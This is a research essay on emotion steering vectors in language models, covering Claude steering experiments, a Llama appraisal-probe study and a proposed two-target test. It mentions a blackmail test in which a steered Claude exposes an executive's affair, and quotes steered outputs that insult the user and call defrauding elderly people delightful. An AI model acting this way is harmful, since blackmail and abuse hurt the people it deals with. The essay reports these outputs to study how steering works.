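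Completions of "He feels" often have no target. When steered with the "angry" vector, Claude described clenched fists, bared teeth and a red background, as if looking at a cartoon, but did not say whom the man was angry at. With "nervous", it invented a doctor whose news the man was waiting for. With "guilty", the man called himself a horrible person, so the target was the man himself.

After "I feel", the emotion was sometimes directed at the conversation. The "loving" vector led Claude to say that it was grateful to be asked and felt warmth in the conversation, and the "happy" vector led it to express delight at connecting with someone new. The vectors were also less specific after "I feel". The "desperate" vector made "angry", "guilty", "afraid" and "nervous" more likely too, whereas after "He feels" each vector made the other emotion words less likely.

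The "hostile" vector produced a much clearer target. The researchers asked Claude to describe what it's like to explain complex scientific concepts in simple terms, and added the vector only to the words for that activity. At a strength of 0.1 (a tenth of the average activation length), Claude gave an ordinary description. At 0.3, it told the user that anyone who tries this is exposing their "own ignorance and insecurity". At 0.5, it dropped the subject of science and called the user a "pathetic little worm".

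In the blackmail test, strong steering with "angry" likewise produced a clear target, the executive whose affair Alex exposed.

### Whether the context or the vector supplies the target

The simplest reading of these results is that the emotion comes from the vector and the target comes from the context. In a conversation between two participants, the user is the obvious target for Claude's hostility. When the prompt was about an unspecified "he", there was no obvious target, and the angry man in Claude's answer wasn't angry at anyone in particular. When the researchers asked "What just happened?" and steered with "angry", Claude wrote one word in capitals but didn't accuse anyone.

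The extraction method also supports this reading, because a vector averaged over so many different characters can't be specific to this user or one particular executive.

However, the vector could still affect what kind of target the emotion gets. The researchers steered with "blissful" and "hostile" in the same way, adding each vector to the words for the activity. At 0.3, "blissful" led Claude to describe defrauding elderly people as "a delightful and heartwarming activity", so the bliss was about the activity. The hostility, however, was directed at the user. Where the researchers added the vectors therefore can't explain the difference.

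One explanation is that most of the "hostile" stories involve hostility toward another person, so the vector would include a component for such targets. Another is that Claude has learned from ordinary text that people direct hostility at someone, whereas they feel blissful about something. It could then direct the hostility at a person even if the vector contained no information about targets.

The strongest steering also made Claude respond to accusations and threats that were not in the prompt. It said that it wouldn't let the user accuse it of anything when the prompt was about defrauding elderly people, and complained that the user was trying to intimidate people when the prompt was about explaining science. The vector may represent part of a typical hostile situation, in which somebody has done something wrong, and that could influence which person in a larger group Claude treats as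 the target. This evidence is weak because, as the researchers warn, such strong steering may degrade Claude's understanding of the prompt.

The target of an emotion doesn't have to come from the context. Steering with the other-speaker "loving" vector made Claude say it missed a woman nobody had mentioned.

When a suitable person is available, the context probably determines who becomes the target. The vector and what the model has learned about the emotion probably limit what kind of target is suitable. These experiments can't separate the two contributions because their prompts contain at most one obvious target. If the user is the only person available, a vector for general hostility and a vector for hostility toward the listener could produce the same insult.

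### Changing who is responsible

According to appraisal theory in psychology, emotions depend on how people evaluate an event, including how pleasant it is and who is responsible for it. Changing who seems responsible is closer to changing an emotion's target than adding an emotion is. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* tried this with 6,800 descriptions of emotional events. The writers had rated their events from 1 to 5 on questions such as how responsible someone else was, which the study calls "other-agency". One writer, who felt pride after baking a strawberry cobbler, rated other-agency 1, while another, who felt fear when a housemate came at them with a knife, rated it 5.

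For each appraisal, the researchers trained a linear probe to predict its rating from Llama 3.2 1B's activations. They took the probe's direction, removed whatever it shared with the directions for the other appraisals, and added the rest to the activations at layer 9. The model then chose an emotion label for the writer.

| Change at layer 9 | Effect on the model's labels |
|---|---|
| More other-agency | More anger |
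| Less other-agency | More guilt |
| Less pleasant, with more other-agency | More anger |
| Less pleasant, with less other-agency | More guilt and fear, no anger |
| More pleasant, with more other-agency | More joy |
| More pleasant, with less other-agency | More pride, no joy |

The introduction also gives raising self-agency, the writer's own responsibility, as an example of how to turn sadness into guilt. But the reported interventions cover only other-agency, pleasantness and predictability. They test the writer's own responsibility at most indirectly, because if nobody else is responsible for an event, the writer may be, or it could have been an accident. The rise in guilt and pride suggests that the model often treated the writer as responsible.

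If guilt is directed at oneself, changing anger to guilt moves the target from another person to the subject. The model may therefore have a direction that separates blaming others from blaming oneself. That direction would not distinguish anger at Ben from anger at Carl, since both are other people. Responsibility also concerns the cause of an emotion, and the model never had to name a target.

A simpler explanation for the results is that the direction for other-agency may partly be a direction from guilt to anger, since angry writers tended to rate other-agency high and guilty writers tended to rate it low. The researchers removed the direction's overlap with the other appraisals but not with the emotions, and they acknowledge that appraisals and emotions may only be correlated in the model. A better test would remove the overlap with the emotions too, then ask the model who was responsible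 for the event instead of how the writer felt.

### A test with two possible targets

The most direct test would give the model two equally suitable targets and measure which one it predicts. For example, Ben has lost Anna's keys and Carl has broken her lamp, and both men are in the kitchen when she comes home. The story stops at "Anna shouted at", and the researcher compares the probabilities of "Ben" and "Carl" as the next word. The scenes should include every combination of name, offence and order of mention, so that none of these favours one man overall.

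The researcher would add each vector only at the tokens of the unfinished sentence. If they added it at "Ben", they might choose the target by where they steered, much as Sofroniew and colleagues chose the object in their preference experiment by steering on particular activities.

| Vector | Choice if only the context determines the target | Choice if a vector can determine the target |
|---|---|---|
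| General "angry" vector | No change | No change |
| Anger at Ben minus anger at Carl | No change | More often Ben |
| Waving at Ben minus waving at Carl | No change | No change |
| Random vector of the same length | No change | No change |

Steering with the waving vector tests whether steering just makes the word "Ben" more likely. If it shifts the choice as much as the anger vector does, the effect is not specific to anger. The researcher should also steer with the anger vector while the model completes "Anna waved at" or answers a question about who broke the lamp. A vector that represents the target of anger should affect these answers much less.

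If the vector had no effect, the model would choose Ben in about half of 400 independent scenes, with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so a rise to 60% would be easy to detect. The model could also write several more sentences for independent readers to rate for anger. To meet Shargel's criterion, the vector should move Anna's anger from one man to the other without making her less angry.

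If steering did change whom Anna shouts at, the next step would be to test it in scenes that give her more reason to shout at one person than the other. Suppose Ben has done nothing and Carl has broken three lamps. A vector that still made Anna shout at Ben would be overriding the context, while one that worked only in balanced scenes would be adding a slight preference.

A variation could test whether story-based vectors carry information about the kind of target. Researchers would compute one "angry" vector from stories about anger at relatives and another from stories about anger at strangers, then use each to steer a model as it writes scenes in which Anna's brother and a stranger have both wronged her. If Anna shouted at her brother more often with the first vector and at the stranger more often with the second, this would show that the vectors reflect the targets in the original stories.
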